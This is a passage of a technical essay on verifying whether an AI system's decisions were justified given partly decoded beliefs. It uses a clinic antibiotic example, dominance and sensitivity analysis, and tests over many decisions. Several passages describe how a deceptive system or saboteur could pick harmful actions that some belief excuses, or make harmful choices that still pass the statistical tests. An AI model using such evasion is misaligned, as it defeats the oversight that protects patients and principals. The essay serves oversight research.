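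This follows from the lemma. Suppose the more risk-averse principal has utility φ(*u*), where φ is increasing and concave, and some mixture beats an action in every state under φ(*u*). Because φ is concave, applying it to the mixture's average *u* gives at least the mixture's average φ(*u*), which is higher than the action's φ(*u*). Because φ is increasing, the mixture's average *u* is then higher than the action's *u* in every state. So any action that is indefensible for the more risk-averse principal is also indefensible for the less risk-averse one.

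Risky actions can also still be justified. The X drug remains the best choice for a system that is nearly certain of X, but a narrower range of beliefs justifies it. When the payoffs are plain days, the X drug is best if the system's probability of X is at least 50%, and using square roots of days raises that threshold to about 63%.

That shrinkage matters when the verifier has decoded some of the system's beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues point out that their result requires the possible beliefs to include certainty of each state. Without that, greater risk aversion can make an action harder to defend. Suppose a probe shows that the system's credence in X is between 40% and 60%. The X drug is defensible for a principal who values outcomes by the number of days, but for a more risk-averse principal who uses the square root of that number, it is wrong under every belief in that range.

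*The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) identifies the changes of utility that never make an undominated action dominated, in any decision problem. Apart from degenerate cases, the change must act on each state separately, be concave within each state, and never reverse the order of outcomes there. The principal can therefore become more cautious by different amounts in different states without any undominated action becoming dominated. A change that pools the states, as insurance does, can make an undominated action dominated.

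If the principal is risk-averse, a verifier who puts raw outcomes into the formula will therefore condemn some cautious actions that served the principal well. But the caution must reflect the principal's attitude to risk. If the principal values every day equally, a system that picks the broad drug because it dislikes risk itself has chosen an action that no belief could justify.

De Oliveira and Lamba also reverse the test, assuming that a person chose rationally and using the choice to learn about her utilities. If she chose the broad drug, it must have been worth at least 5 to her. The verifier can't use one action both to infer utilities this way and to test whether the system chose well for the principal, because the inference assumes that it did.

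### Is the test too permissive?

When none of the system's beliefs have been decoded, any action that would be best in at least one state passes the test, because the system might have been certain of that state. Giving antibiotics to a patient with a broken ankle and no sign of infection would pass, for example. Economists met the same difficulty in game theory. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) argues that rationality alone gives no reason to discard any strategy in a set that is often large. De Oliveira and Lamba accept that their own criterion is permissive, but reply that "it is not vacuous", because it rules out some choices.

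That reply is correct, as the pill and the broad drug show, but it doesn't fully answer the worry for AI systems. A system that meant harm and expected the test could take only harmful actions that some belief would excuse, such as treating a patient while privately expecting an allergic reaction. Testing a single action is therefore much better at catching blunders and undisguised faults than at catching a careful deceiver.

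The verifier could apply a stricter rule, which Troffaes discusses under the name Γ-maximin, and require the action with the best worst case over the credal set, but this works badly. In the clinic, the worst case for treating is −40 and for withholding 0, so the verifier would have to condemn every system that gave the antibiotic without an allergy probe in place, including those that had good reason to rule out an allergy. In the coin example, the verifier would have to require the sure payment of 2.35, which the belief-relative criterion condemns because it is not the best option under any compatible belief.

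The rule is permissive mostly because the credal set is large, so the verifier gains more by shrinking the set than by changing the rule. The clinic table shows how much one more reading can help. Evidence from several actions may also help, but dominance needs a more careful definition for a sequence, because the system may learn something between actions.

When the verdict is undetermined, the regret interval still shows how much the principal could have lost. If the system's probability of an allergy is read as 19%, the principal can have lost at most 0.7 from either action, and the verifier can reasonably leave the question open. If that probability is unread, the principal may have lost 40 from treating. The linear program also shows what the system must have believed for withholding to be right. If it put the chance of infection at 90%, it must have put the chance of an allergy at 17.6%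 or more, about nine times the base rate. The verifier can then ask how strong the unread evidence would have to be to produce such a belief.

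## How strong would the unread evidence have to be?

When the verdict on withholding the antibiotic is undetermined, the verifier can still reach a conditional one. Either the system had strong enough unread evidence of an allergy, or it should have treated the patient. The verifier can calculate how strong that evidence would have to be from the payoffs, the decoded belief about infection and its own starting estimate for the allergy, without reading anything more.

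### From a break-even credence to a likelihood ratio

The clinic's break-even credence depends only on G, the average gain from treating a patient who has no allergy, and H, the harm from treating one who has:

**q\* = G / (G + H) = 8.8 / 48.8 ≈ 18.0%**

Doctors have a version of this calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If "no allergy" replaces the disease, the formula gives 82%, so a doctor should treat only if at least 82% sure that the patient has no allergy.

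The next step is to ask what evidence would take someone from the 2% base rate to 18%. Evidence multiplies the odds of an allergy by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient is allergic than if not. The break-even odds are G/H, or 0.22, and a base rate π corresponds to odds of π/(1 − π). The likelihood ratio needed is therefore

**L\* = (G / H) × (1 − π) / π = 0.22 × 49 ≈ 10.8**

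Some of the evidence in the clinic was stronger than this. The line in the notes that raised the system's credence from 2% to 30% had a likelihood ratio of 21. The blood count that doubled it from 2% to 4% had a ratio of only about 2, and it would take four independent findings of that strength to justify withholding.

How strong the evidence would have to be depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to favour allergy by about 22 to 1, and at 5%, by 4.2 to 1. A verifier who takes the 2% figure from the wrong group of patients can therefore make a weak excuse look strong or a strong one look weak.

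The conditional verdict also assumes that the system weighs evidence properly. Strictly, the verifier knows only that either the system's odds were at least 10.8 times the base-rate odds, for good reasons or bad, or withholding was wrong.

### The smallest change of belief that excuses an action

A single likelihood ratio is enough when one unread proposition matters. With many states, the verifier needs a way to measure how far one complete probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the verifier's own distribution and *b* is one that the system might hold, it is

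**D(b‖p) = Σ b(s) log [b(s) / p(s)]**

This is the average of log(*b*/*p*) over all states, weighted by *b*. It is zero when *b* and *p* are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

Let d(s) be the payoff of the competing action minus the payoff of the chosen one, and let *m* be the decoded value of a quantity *f*, such as 0.9 for infection. The verifier looks for the *b* with the smallest divergence from *p* that satisfies E_b[d] ≤ 0, so that the chosen action was at least as good, and E_b[f] = m, so that *b* fits the reading. The solution reweights *p* exponentially:

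**b\*(s) = p(s) · exp(−λd(s) + μf(s)) / Z**

Here λ is zero or positive and makes the two actions equally good, μ keeps the decoded quantity at *m*, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the action was already best under *p*, λ is zero and no shift is needed.

To see why nothing closer will do, take any other *b* that meets both conditions. Its divergence from *p* splits into two parts:

**D(b‖p) = D(b‖b\*) + E_b[log(b\*/p)]**

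The first part is never negative. The second equals −λE_b[d] + μm − log Z, using natural logarithms. Since E_b[d] is zero or less, the second part is at least μm − log Z, which is the divergence of *b\** from *p*. So *b* is at least as far from *p* as *b\** is.

In the clinic, λ is about 0.048:

| Patient | Verifier's probability | Closest belief that excuses withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, not allergic | 0.882 | 0.733 |
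| Infected and allergic | 0.018 | 0.167 |
| Allergic, not infected | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Neither | 0.098 | 0.089 |

The divergence is about 0.36 bits, roughly the distance between thinking a coin is fair and being 84% sure it will land heads. The reweighting also describes the evidence that would produce the new belief, which would be about 11 times as likely with an allergy as without one among infected patients, but only 6 times as likely among uninfected ones. An allergy affects the case for treatment more when the patient is infected, so the closest excuse raises the probability of an allergy more for infected patients.

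Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use the same exponential reweighting to measure how far a population would have to change before a statistical finding vanished. They convert the divergence into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the slightest change would be enough, and treat anything above 0.6 as a warning. The clinic case scores about 0.78, so by their rule the argument against withholding is fragile. But they based that threshold on experience with data sets, and it may not suit a system's beliefs.

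The number of bits is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence must be. If only one patient in a thousand had the allergy, the evidence would have to favour it by 220 to 1 instead of 10.8 to 1, but the divergence would rise only to about 1.1 bits. The likelihood ratio is more informative when the excuse depends on one rare condition. The divergence is more useful when the excuse could come from many small shifts across states that have no single name.

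With several competing actions, the excusing belief has to make the chosen action at least as good as each of them, and the exponent gets one multiplier for each comparison. If the action is worse than some mixture of the others in every state, no such belief exists. The divergence is infinite for any belief that gives weight to a state the verifier has ruled out. A verifier who gave allergy a probability of zero would conclude that no finite shift could excuse withholding, when the mistake was the verifier's own omission of allergy from the possible states.

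The verifier may not care about small losses. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start from a tolerable loss and find the smallest shift that would push the loss above that level, because people can usually name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible shift. The clinic can use the idea in the other direction. If the principal would overlook a loss of up to 2, evidence of 7.9 to 1 would be enough to let withholding pass.

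### What a cap buys

Suppose the verifier can show that no evidence available to the system could favour allergy by more than 5 to 1. The system's odds on allergy are then at most 5/49, and its credence is at most 9.3%. Withholding loses at least 8.8 − 48.8 × 0.093, or about 4.3, so the verifier can condemn the action instead of leaving the verdict undetermined. If the system might also think that the allergy occurs only in infected patients, the loss is still at least 4.2.

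The same cap on the strength of the unread evidence is enough to clear a system that treated the patient, provided its only alternative was to withhold treatment. Both verdicts are settled if the cap is below 10.8 to 1 and remain open if it is higher.

The cap has to apply to the combined strength of everything the system knew, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two sources that could each favour allergy by 5 to 1 could jointly favour it by 25 to 1, which would raise the credence to 34% and make withholding right. The calculation must also use the right starting credence, since a system that began at 5% instead of 2% would reach 21% on evidence of 5 to 1.

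Condemning an action on the basis of a cap on the strength of the unread evidence raises the earlier problem about weighing evidence. The cap shows that the system either acted against its own beliefs or gave the allergy more credence than its evidence could support. The second is an error in reasoning, which the belief-relative criterion does not count against the action.

The verifier could cap the divergence instead. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews methods that calculate an action's worst expected loss across all beliefs within a fixed distance of a reference belief. The economists Hansen and Sargent developed this approach for macroeconomic models. In the clinic, limiting the shift in the allergy belief to 0.1 bits has almost the same effect as the cap of 5 to 1. But the likelihood ratio is easier to defend, because one can count how often a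 phrase appears in the notes of patients with and without the allergy, while it is hard to say how many bits a page of notes could shift the belief.

### The same question in causal inference

Statisticians call this kind of reasoning sensitivity analysis. They use it when researchers compare treated and untreated people without having assigned the treatment at random. The difference between the groups may then come from an unmeasured confounder, a hidden factor that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

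The classic case is smoking. In 1958, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer (Zhang and Small, 2026, *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*). Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which they thought implausible. Researchers later found genetic variants that affect both, but two copies raised the odds of lung cancer, at a fixed level of smoking, by a factor of only 1.7. Fisher was right that a hidden cause existed, but it was too weak to explain the association.

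Paul Rosenbaum turned the argument into a general model in 1987. His sensitivity parameter Γ is the largest factor by which two people with the same recorded characteristics may differ in their odds of receiving the treatment. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) applies the model to a study that matched smokers with non-smokers. In 122 pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those he was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and there were no hidden bias, the smoker would be the one who died in about half of the 122 pairs, or 61. Hidden bias alone could raise the chance that the dead man was the smoker to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). At a Γ of 5.6 that is 85%, or about 104 pairs, so the observed 110 is no longer convincing evidence that smoking had an effect.

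The figure of 5.6 assumes the worst case, in which every man who died had the hidden factor and his partner did not. Lin and colleagues relax this by requiring each man's chance of having the factor to lie between 10% and 90%, and Γ then has to reach 14.5 to overturn the finding. A verifier judging a single action cannot make a similar assumption, because that patient's notes may be the ones that contain decisive evidence. The assumption becomes possible when the verifier is judging many actions and can consider how often such evidence could turn up.

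The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the odds of treatment given a person's record differ by a factor of at most Γ from the odds given both the record and the hidden facts. If half the patients with a certain record get a drug and Γ is 2, the true chance of getting it for any one of them is between a third and two thirds. This limit is closely related to a cap on evidence because, by Bayes' theorem, the same factor is how much more common a given response to the drug would be among those who got it than among those who did not. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) therefore restates the model as a bounded reweighting of one group's outcomes to match the other's.

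Researchers have also used these models to judge decision rules. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, studied 165,055 criminal cases in which a judge either released a defendant before trial or required bail. Judges see things that the data omit, such as a defendant's demeanour, and these omissions can mislead. For example, if young men were the riskiest group and judges required bail from all of them, data that omitted gender would make young defendants look safer than old ones, because the only young people released would be women.

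The judges released 69% of defendants, and 13% of all defendants failed to appear in court. After allowing for hidden information, Jung and colleagues estimated that some simple rules would release more people, with fewer failing to appear. A conclusion about a decision rule can therefore hold even when much of the evidence is unread.

They simulated data in which they knew the true outcomes, then hid most of the defendants' characteristics. An earlier method used a cap picked by convention, assuming that a hidden factor could at most double or triple the relevant odds. Its ranges often missed the truth and stayed about the same width however much was hidden. A Bayesian method that used the data to help estimate the hidden factor's strength did better, but it depends on a model of how that factor works.

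A cap can also be too generous. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) choose the treatment rule with the smallest worst-case regret against current practice, given a cap Γ. They tested this method on hormone therapy. Observational data had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a randomised trial was stopped early because the disease had increased. They learned rules from the observational data and scored them on the trial, using blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment as the outcome. When the benefit was moderate, rules that ignored hidden factors did harm, while some cautious rules helped. The cautious rules did worse when treatment was good for almost everyone, because they kept defaulting to no treatment.

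Statisticians are still refining the method. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes Kallus and Zhou's bounds as not sharp, meaning wider than necessary. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for worst-case welfare under the same cap. Neither paper supplies the cap. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) points out that no finite cap holds for some hidden factors, because a factor that can take any value can shift the odds by any amount. It limits the factor's overall strength instead, which helps with a policy that covers thousands of people but still allows overwhelming evidence in the one case a verifier has to judge.

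### Where could a cap for an AI system come from?

One way to choose a cap is to compare hidden evidence with recorded evidence. Kallus and Zhou measure how much the odds of treatment change when they leave out each recorded variable in turn, then ask whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter as much. In their hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by no more than about a fifth, though age mattered more. A clinic could do the same with the items in a patient's file. If the strongest known item multiplies the odds of an allergy by 3, the clinic would need a reason to think a hidden item could multiply them by 10.8.

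The comparison is only as good as the list of known items. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study by Cameron and Linus Pauling, in which terminal cancer patients given vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients without it. Even at the cautious end of the estimate, hidden factors would have had to account for 100 days of survival. They could have, because the study matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour but not on stage of disease, and doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no effect. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that sensitivity analysis cannot replace a good choice of what to measure.

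For an AI system, it is easiest to set an upper limit on the strength of evidence from its input, because the verifier can keep a copy. If the system saw only a temperature chart and a swab result, the verifier can use data from past patients to estimate how strongly such results could point to an allergy. This is harder for longer inputs, because ten details that each look trivial may be strong evidence in combination, and a statistical model may miss evidence that the system detects.

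If the system can use tools, there is no limit to how strong its unread evidence could be. A single check of an allergy register could favour an allergy by a thousand to one, so a cap of 5 to 1 is credible only if the system had no access to the register or there is a complete log of what it looked up. The same applies to notes saved from earlier sessions and to messages from other systems.

Evidence from training is the hardest to bound. A language model learns from more text than anyone can check for relevant facts, and the record of a particular case doesn't show what it learned. Demski's imagined AI with a million digits of pi in memory would know that the bet was lost without any input. Training also sets the system's starting credence and determines how it interprets its inputs. A verifier might learn nothing from the name of an unfamiliar medicine in a patient's file, while a system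 that had learned that doctors mostly prescribe it after allergic reactions would treat the name as strong evidence. If the verifier used only its own knowledge to cap the strength of the evidence from the inputs, the cap would then be too low. Leaving a fact out of training is also much harder than leaving an item out of a file, because it requires training the system again.

Training is less of a threat when the unread fact is private or recent. The system cannot have learned in training about a reaction that one patient had last week, though it may have learned to recognise the signs. In a test, the verifier can also decide at random, after training, which invented patients have an allergy and what hints their files contain. Zhang and Small give a similar reason for trusting a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash. The study included only drivers who were not at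 fault, for whom the crash was close to random, so even a modest hidden bias seemed unlikely. A cap based on random assignment applies only to the test, not to the clinic's real patients, and if the system suspects that the test patients are invented, that is another unread belief that may affect what it does. With real patients, the verifier might search the system's activations for signs that it knew of an allergy, but finding none supports a cap only if the search would have found any that were there.

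## What do many decisions show that one cannot?

A verifier who judges a single decision can rarely rule out that the patient's notes held overwhelming evidence of an allergy. But if few patients have the allergy, such evidence cannot appear in most patients' notes. When a system withholds the antibiotic very often, unread evidence can explain only some of those decisions. The verifier can work out how many without assuming a limit on how strong the evidence was in any one case.

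Suppose the verifier collects 1,000 cases in which the probe for infection returned 0.9. Later allergy tests show that 20 of the patients were allergic. The verifier still cannot read the system's credence in an allergy for any patient.

### Beliefs average out

Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem cannot expect new evidence to raise her credence on average. Suppose a system starts with a 2% credence in an allergy, and 3% of files contain a note that raises it to 30%. Those files contribute 0.9 percentage points to the average credence. For the average to stay at 2%, credence in the other 97% of files must average about 1.1%. It falls in those files because the absence of a note is weak evidence against an allergy.

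Economists call this requirement Bayes plausibility. Caplin (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, takes it from a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow on how to persuade someone by choosing what information she receives. The proof is short. If π is the starting credence, the credence after seeing evidence *e* is q(e) = π · Pr(e | allergy) / Pr(e). Multiplying by Pr(e) and adding up over all the evidence that might appear gives

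**Σ Pr(e) q(e) = π Σ Pr(e | allergy) = π**

because the probabilities of the different pieces of evidence, given an allergy, add up to 1.

So far this describes only what the system expects. To apply it to real patients, the verifier has to assume that the system's beliefs are accurate on average, so that when it gives patients a 30% chance of an allergy, about 30% of them have one. That is a strong assumption, but we will assume for now that it holds.

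### How many cases can unread evidence excuse?

If the system's beliefs are accurate on average, its credences in an allergy across the 1,000 cases add up to 20, the number of allergic patients. Withholding is right only where the credence is at least 18.03%. Unread evidence can therefore justify withholding in at most 110 cases, because 111 credences that high would add up to more than 20.

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. With π for the share of allergic patients and q\* for the break-even credence,

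**share of cases with q ≥ q\* ≤ π / q\* = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 11%**

The limit depends on the decoded belief, because a patient who is less likely to be infected has less to gain from treatment:

| Decoded probability of infection | Break-even credence in an allergy | Most cases that unread evidence can excuse, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.0% | 110 |
| 0.7 | 13.8% | 145 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 220 |
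| 0.3 | 3.8% | 520 |

Each row assumes that 20 patients are allergic and that infection and allergy are independent. If the system thought that only infected patients had the allergy, the break-even credence in the first row would fall to 17.6% and the limit would rise to 113.

These numbers alone cannot justify a limit below 110. Suppose a warning flag appears in the files of all 20 allergic patients and 90 of the others, and nothing else in the files is relevant to allergies. A flagged patient then has a 20 in 110 chance of an allergy, or 18.2%, and an unflagged patient has none. A system that reads the flags is right to withhold the drug from all 110 flagged patients and treat the other 890. The flag is 10.9 times as common among allergic patients as among the others, just above the 10.8 to 1 ratio that a single excuse requires.

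Now suppose the system withheld the drug from 200 patients. Unread evidence can justify at most 110 of those decisions, so at least 90 were wrong by the system's own beliefs, although the verifier cannot tell which. Even if all 20 allergic patients were in this group, they would make up only 10% of it, and treating the whole group would have gained an average of 0.9 × 8.8 − 0.1 × 40, or about 3.9 per patient. The gain would have been larger if some of the allergic patients were outside the group.

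A verifier who knows the 2% base rate, but not how many of these patients were allergic, has to allow for chance. If the cases are independent and the evidence favours withholding as much as possible, the number of justified decisions would average 111, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 120 could easily occur by chance, but 200 is about nine standard deviations too high.

The same reasoning limits how much harm a system can knowingly do while appearing to act well. A system that treats one patient may be certain that the patient will have an allergic reaction, which would mean a loss of 40 for the principal. If it treats all 1,000 patients, the worst possibility is that it recognised each of the 20 who were allergic and treated them anyway. The principal would then lose 800 in total, or 0.8 per patient. The verifier has still not cleared the system, but the largest possible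 loss per decision is a fiftieth of what it was for a single patient.

### The no-improving-switch test

The later allergy tests also show which patients were allergic, information that a count of withheld treatments doesn't use. Suppose the system withheld the drug from 100 patients, which is within the limit, but only five turned out to be allergic. Treating all 100 would have gained 0.95 × 8.8 − 0.05 × 40, or about 6.4 per patient, so no unread evidence could justify the decisions as a set.

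To state the test in general, let P(a, s) be the share of cases in which the system took action *a* and the true state was *s*. For every action *a* that the system took and every alternative *a′*, the test requires

**Σ P(a, s) [u(a, s) − u(a′, s)] ≥ 0**

where the sum runs over the states. In words, replacing *a* by *a′* wherever the system chose *a* must not raise average utility. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show that this condition characterises the choices of someone who updates by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected utility.

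Such a person passes because *a* was at least as good as *a′* by her beliefs each time she chose it, even if her reasons differed from case to case. If her beliefs are accurate on average, *a* must also have done at least as well as *a′* across those cases together.

Conversely, if the choices pass, some information would justify all of them, and the verifier can describe that information without knowing anything about notes or test results. Suppose the system learns only a recommendation about each patient, "treat" or "withhold", matching the action it took. Its credence in an allergy after hearing "withhold" would be the share of allergic patients among those from whom it withheld the drug. Caplin calls a belief calculated this way a revealed posterior. Passing the test means each action was best given its revealed posterior, so the system would have been right to follow every recommendation.

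Game theorists reached the same inequality by a different route. In a 2016 paper, Bergemann and Morris imagined a mediator who knows the true state and privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations are obedient if every player wants to follow them. In *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha (2020) explain that, for a single decision-maker, some information could produce a pattern of choices exactly when obedient recommendations could produce it. The verifier therefore doesn't have to search through every possible combination of hidden evidence.

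Caplin and Martin (2011), in a working paper with the same title as their article, give a simple case that fails. A screen has two positions. Prize A is behind the first and prize B behind the second 80% of the time, and they are swapped the other 20%. Someone picks each position half the time, however the prizes are arranged. If she prefers A, always picking the first position would raise her chance of getting it from 20% to 80% in the cases where she now picks the second. If she prefers B, always picking the second would help just as much. She could not do better by changing her choices only if she doesn't care which prize she gets.

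In Caplin and Martin's experiment, people made many mistakes, but no wholesale switch from one action to another would have improved their choices. Their test allows any utility function that fits the data, but the verifier must use the principal's. A system that consistently pursued its own aims could therefore pass their test and fail the verifier's.

The verifier can sharpen the test by running it separately for each value of a decoded belief. This is fair because the system held that belief when it acted and could have taken it into account. Splitting the cases by something the system did not believe at the time, such as the later result of an allergy test, would condemn it for not using information it did not have.

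Passing does not show that each decision was right. Suppose a saboteur knows which 20 patients are allergic. It withholds the drug from them and from 90 others it knows could safely take it. The principal loses 90 × 8.8 = 792, but the saboteur's record is identical to that of the honest system that followed the warning flags. A saboteur can therefore do harm and still pass, but only if it makes few enough bad decisions for the good ones to offset.

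### When nobody records the outcomes

Many clinics would never test the untreated patients for allergies. The verifier would then know how often the system withheld the drug and how common the allergy is, but not how often the system withheld the drug from patients with the allergy. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. One of its examples is an analyst who knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who go on to reoffend.

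In their formulation, the analyst looks for a table π(a, s) of joint probabilities that meets three conditions:

- Obedience holds: Σ π(a, s)[u(a, s) − u(a′, s)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions, summing over states.
- The probabilities for each state add up to its prior probability, as Bayes plausibility requires.
- The probabilities for each action add up to how often the decision-maker took it.

If no such table exists, no information could have produced the choices. Doval and colleagues show that a finite list of inequalities determines whether such a table exists, and they write out the list for several kinds of problem, including every choice between two actions. In the clinic, the limit of 110 withheld treatments is one of these inequalities. The verifier could have calculated it from the 2% base rate, without any allergy tests.

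The calculation also works in reverse. If the system withheld the drug from 20% of patients with a decoded infection probability of 0.9, its choices can be justified only if the share of allergic patients is between 3.6% (0.2 × 18%) and 34%. Above 34%, some of the patients it treated should have gone without the drug. A verifier who is unsure of the base rate can therefore check whether any figure in that range is plausible for the clinic.

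The test must restrict the prior or the utilities. Doval and colleagues point out that if both are free, any set of decisions passes, because the analyst can choose a prior and utilities that make the decision-maker indifferent between all the actions she took. The verifier avoids this problem by taking the principal's utility function as known.

Assumptions about missing information can change the conclusions. Gualdani and Sinha used survey data on the 2017 British general election to estimate how voters weigh the parties' positions. They first assumed that voters knew everything about the less publicised issues and the candidates' qualities, then that voters knew nothing about them. Finally, they left open what voters knew about them. Several conclusions from the first two analyses were no longer clear in the third.

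### Why stopping halfway can be rational

An AI system often takes several actions in a row and learns something between them, so judging the whole sequence as if it were one action can be unfair. De Oliveira and Lamba give the example of a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. Completing both rounds returns 4 if conditions are good, but the project returns nothing if they are bad.

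| Conditions | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests once and then pulls back loses 1 whether conditions are good or bad. She would have done better never to invest, so by the ordinary definition her sequence of actions is dominated. De Oliveira and Lamba call it "apparently dominated" because she may have had good reasons for both steps. She may have been confident at first that conditions were good, then received bad news after the first round. After the first payment, continuing is worthwhile only if she thinks the probability of good conditions is at least 25%.

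The critic is wrong to offer her an alternative that she could not have followed. "Do not invest if you are going to pull back later" is useless advice at the first round, because she does not yet know whether she will pull back. She could have followed the advice never to invest, but then she would have missed the gain of 2 when conditions were good and she carried on.

De Oliveira and Lamba make this precise with deviation rules. A deviation rule assigns replacement actions, possibly chosen at random, to every sequence of actions the agent might have taken. The rule is adapted if each replacement depends only on what she would have done up to that point. She could therefore have followed an adapted rule with the information she had.

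A sequence is truly dominated if some adapted rule does strictly better along that sequence in every state, and no worse along any other sequence in any state. The executive's sequence is not truly dominated, because every adapted rule that improves on it lowers her payoff along some other sequence in at least one state.

### Three tests for sequences

The three theorems of de Oliveira and Lamba differ in what the verifier has observed.

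- With one sequence of actions, no information can justify it if and only if it is truly dominated.
- With many sequences and the true state in each case, no information can justify the pattern if and only if some adapted rule would have raised the average payoff.
- With many sequences but no record of the states, the verifier takes each rule's gain in the worst state for each sequence, then averages those gains by how often each sequence occurred. No information can justify the pattern if and only if some adapted rule has a positive average.

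The test for a single sequence extends the Wald–Pearce lemma for single actions. The test with known states extends the no-improving-switch test by allowing only switches that the agent could have made at the time.

For the executives, the third test gives an exact ceiling. Suppose a share γ of a large group of firms invest and pull back, and the rest invest twice. The rule "never invest" gains 1 for each firm that pulled back. In the worst state, it loses 2 for each firm that invested twice. Its average gain is therefore at least

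**γ − 2(1 − γ) = 3γ − 2**

which is positive if γ is above two thirds. If more than two thirds of the firms pull back, they would have done better by never investing, whatever information they had.

The following information brings the share to exactly two thirds. Good and bad conditions start out equally likely, and the firms learn nothing before the first round. Before the second round, a firm facing bad conditions always receives bad news, while a firm facing good conditions receives good news two thirds of the time and bad news otherwise, so two thirds of all firms receive bad news. For them, the probability of good conditions is 25%, just low enough to make pulling back acceptable. Investing in the first round is also just acceptable, because a one-third chance of gaining 2 balances a two-thirds chance of losing 1.

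Knowing the states makes the test stricter. Suppose 60 firms out of 100 pull back and the other 40 invest twice, which is below the ceiling. If 30 of the 60 abandoned projects had good conditions, those 60 firms would have averaged 0 by carrying on instead of losing 1 each. They could have followed the rule "carry on whenever you are about to pull back", because it depends only on what they were about to do.

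In all three tests, linear programming can find the best rule without checking each one. De Oliveira and Lamba note that even this small example has 27 rules without random choices, of which only three matter.

The two tests on many sequences require the evidence in different cases to be independent. The firms need not all have the same kind of information, because a mixture of justifiable patterns is itself justifiable. But if every firm faces the same conditions and hears the same public news, first encouraging and then discouraging, all of them may reasonably pull back, which would be far above the two-thirds ceiling. The clinic's limit of 110 has the same weakness. If a hospital computer wrongly adds the same allergy warning to all 1,000 files, a sensible system may withhold the drug every time. A verifier should therefore check whether the cases share a source of evidence before counting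 them as separate decisions.

### How long is it reasonable to wait?

An AI system that keeps postponing a decision may be gathering useful information or merely failing to act. De Oliveira and Lamba consider a firm that must bet on one of two technologies. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but waiting multiplies either payoff by a factor δ between 0 and 1.

A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, and a firm that bets at once gets at least 3, so waiting is indefensible if δ is below 3/5. Choosing between the two technologies by coin toss raises that threshold to 4/5. The coin toss has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, so no information can justify waiting if 5δ is less than 4.

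At 4/5 or above, one piece of information is enough to justify waiting. The firm may have thought the two technologies equally likely to succeed and expected to learn which one would before betting. The coin toss is an adapted rule, but "make now the bet you would make after waiting" is not, because the firm doesn't yet know which bet that will be.

In a large group of firms, the verifier can also calculate the largest share that can justifiably wait and then all make the same bet. De Oliveira and Lamba show that this share is 3 − 2/δ when δ is at least 4/5. If waiting reduces the payoff by a tenth (δ = 0.9), at most 78% of firms can justifiably wait and then choose the first technology. A larger share would mean that most of them could have made that bet at the start.

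In the clinic, choosing at random between the two narrow drugs is worth, on average, half as much as giving the right one, so waiting for a laboratory result is defensible only if treatment will still have at least half its value when the result arrives.

### Actions that bring information

In this model, the same information arrives whatever the agent does. That fits an executive waiting for market news, but not an AI system that decides which files to open or which tests to order. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the test for a single sequence to cases where the information depends on the agent's own actions.

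In one example, an agent chooses twice between left, centre and right. Left always pays nothing. Centre pays 1 in one state, and right pays 1 in the other. Choosing left and then centre is truly dominated, because tossing a coin between centre and right in the first round would have gained 1/2 on average in either state. But suppose the two states are equally likely and choosing left reveals which one is true. The agent then earns nothing in the first round and 1 in the second. An agent that avoids left must guess twice, which also earns 1 on average, so choosing left was as good as any other choice.

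Makris and Renou therefore use a stricter notion, sure dominance. A sequence of actions is surely dominated if the agent has an alternative plan that leaves her better off in every state, no matter when she first departs from the sequence or what she is told afterwards. Some information can justify a sequence if and only if it is not surely dominated.

For a clinic system, this changes the verdict on actions whose only immediate effect is to cost money. A blood test that costs 1 has the same immediate payoff as the inert pill, but it reveals any allergy, so the system can give the drug only to patients who can take it. When the probability of infection is 90%, the test is worth ordering if the system's credence in an allergy is between 2.5% and about 89%. A verifier who ignored what the test reveals would judge it to be as bad as the pill.

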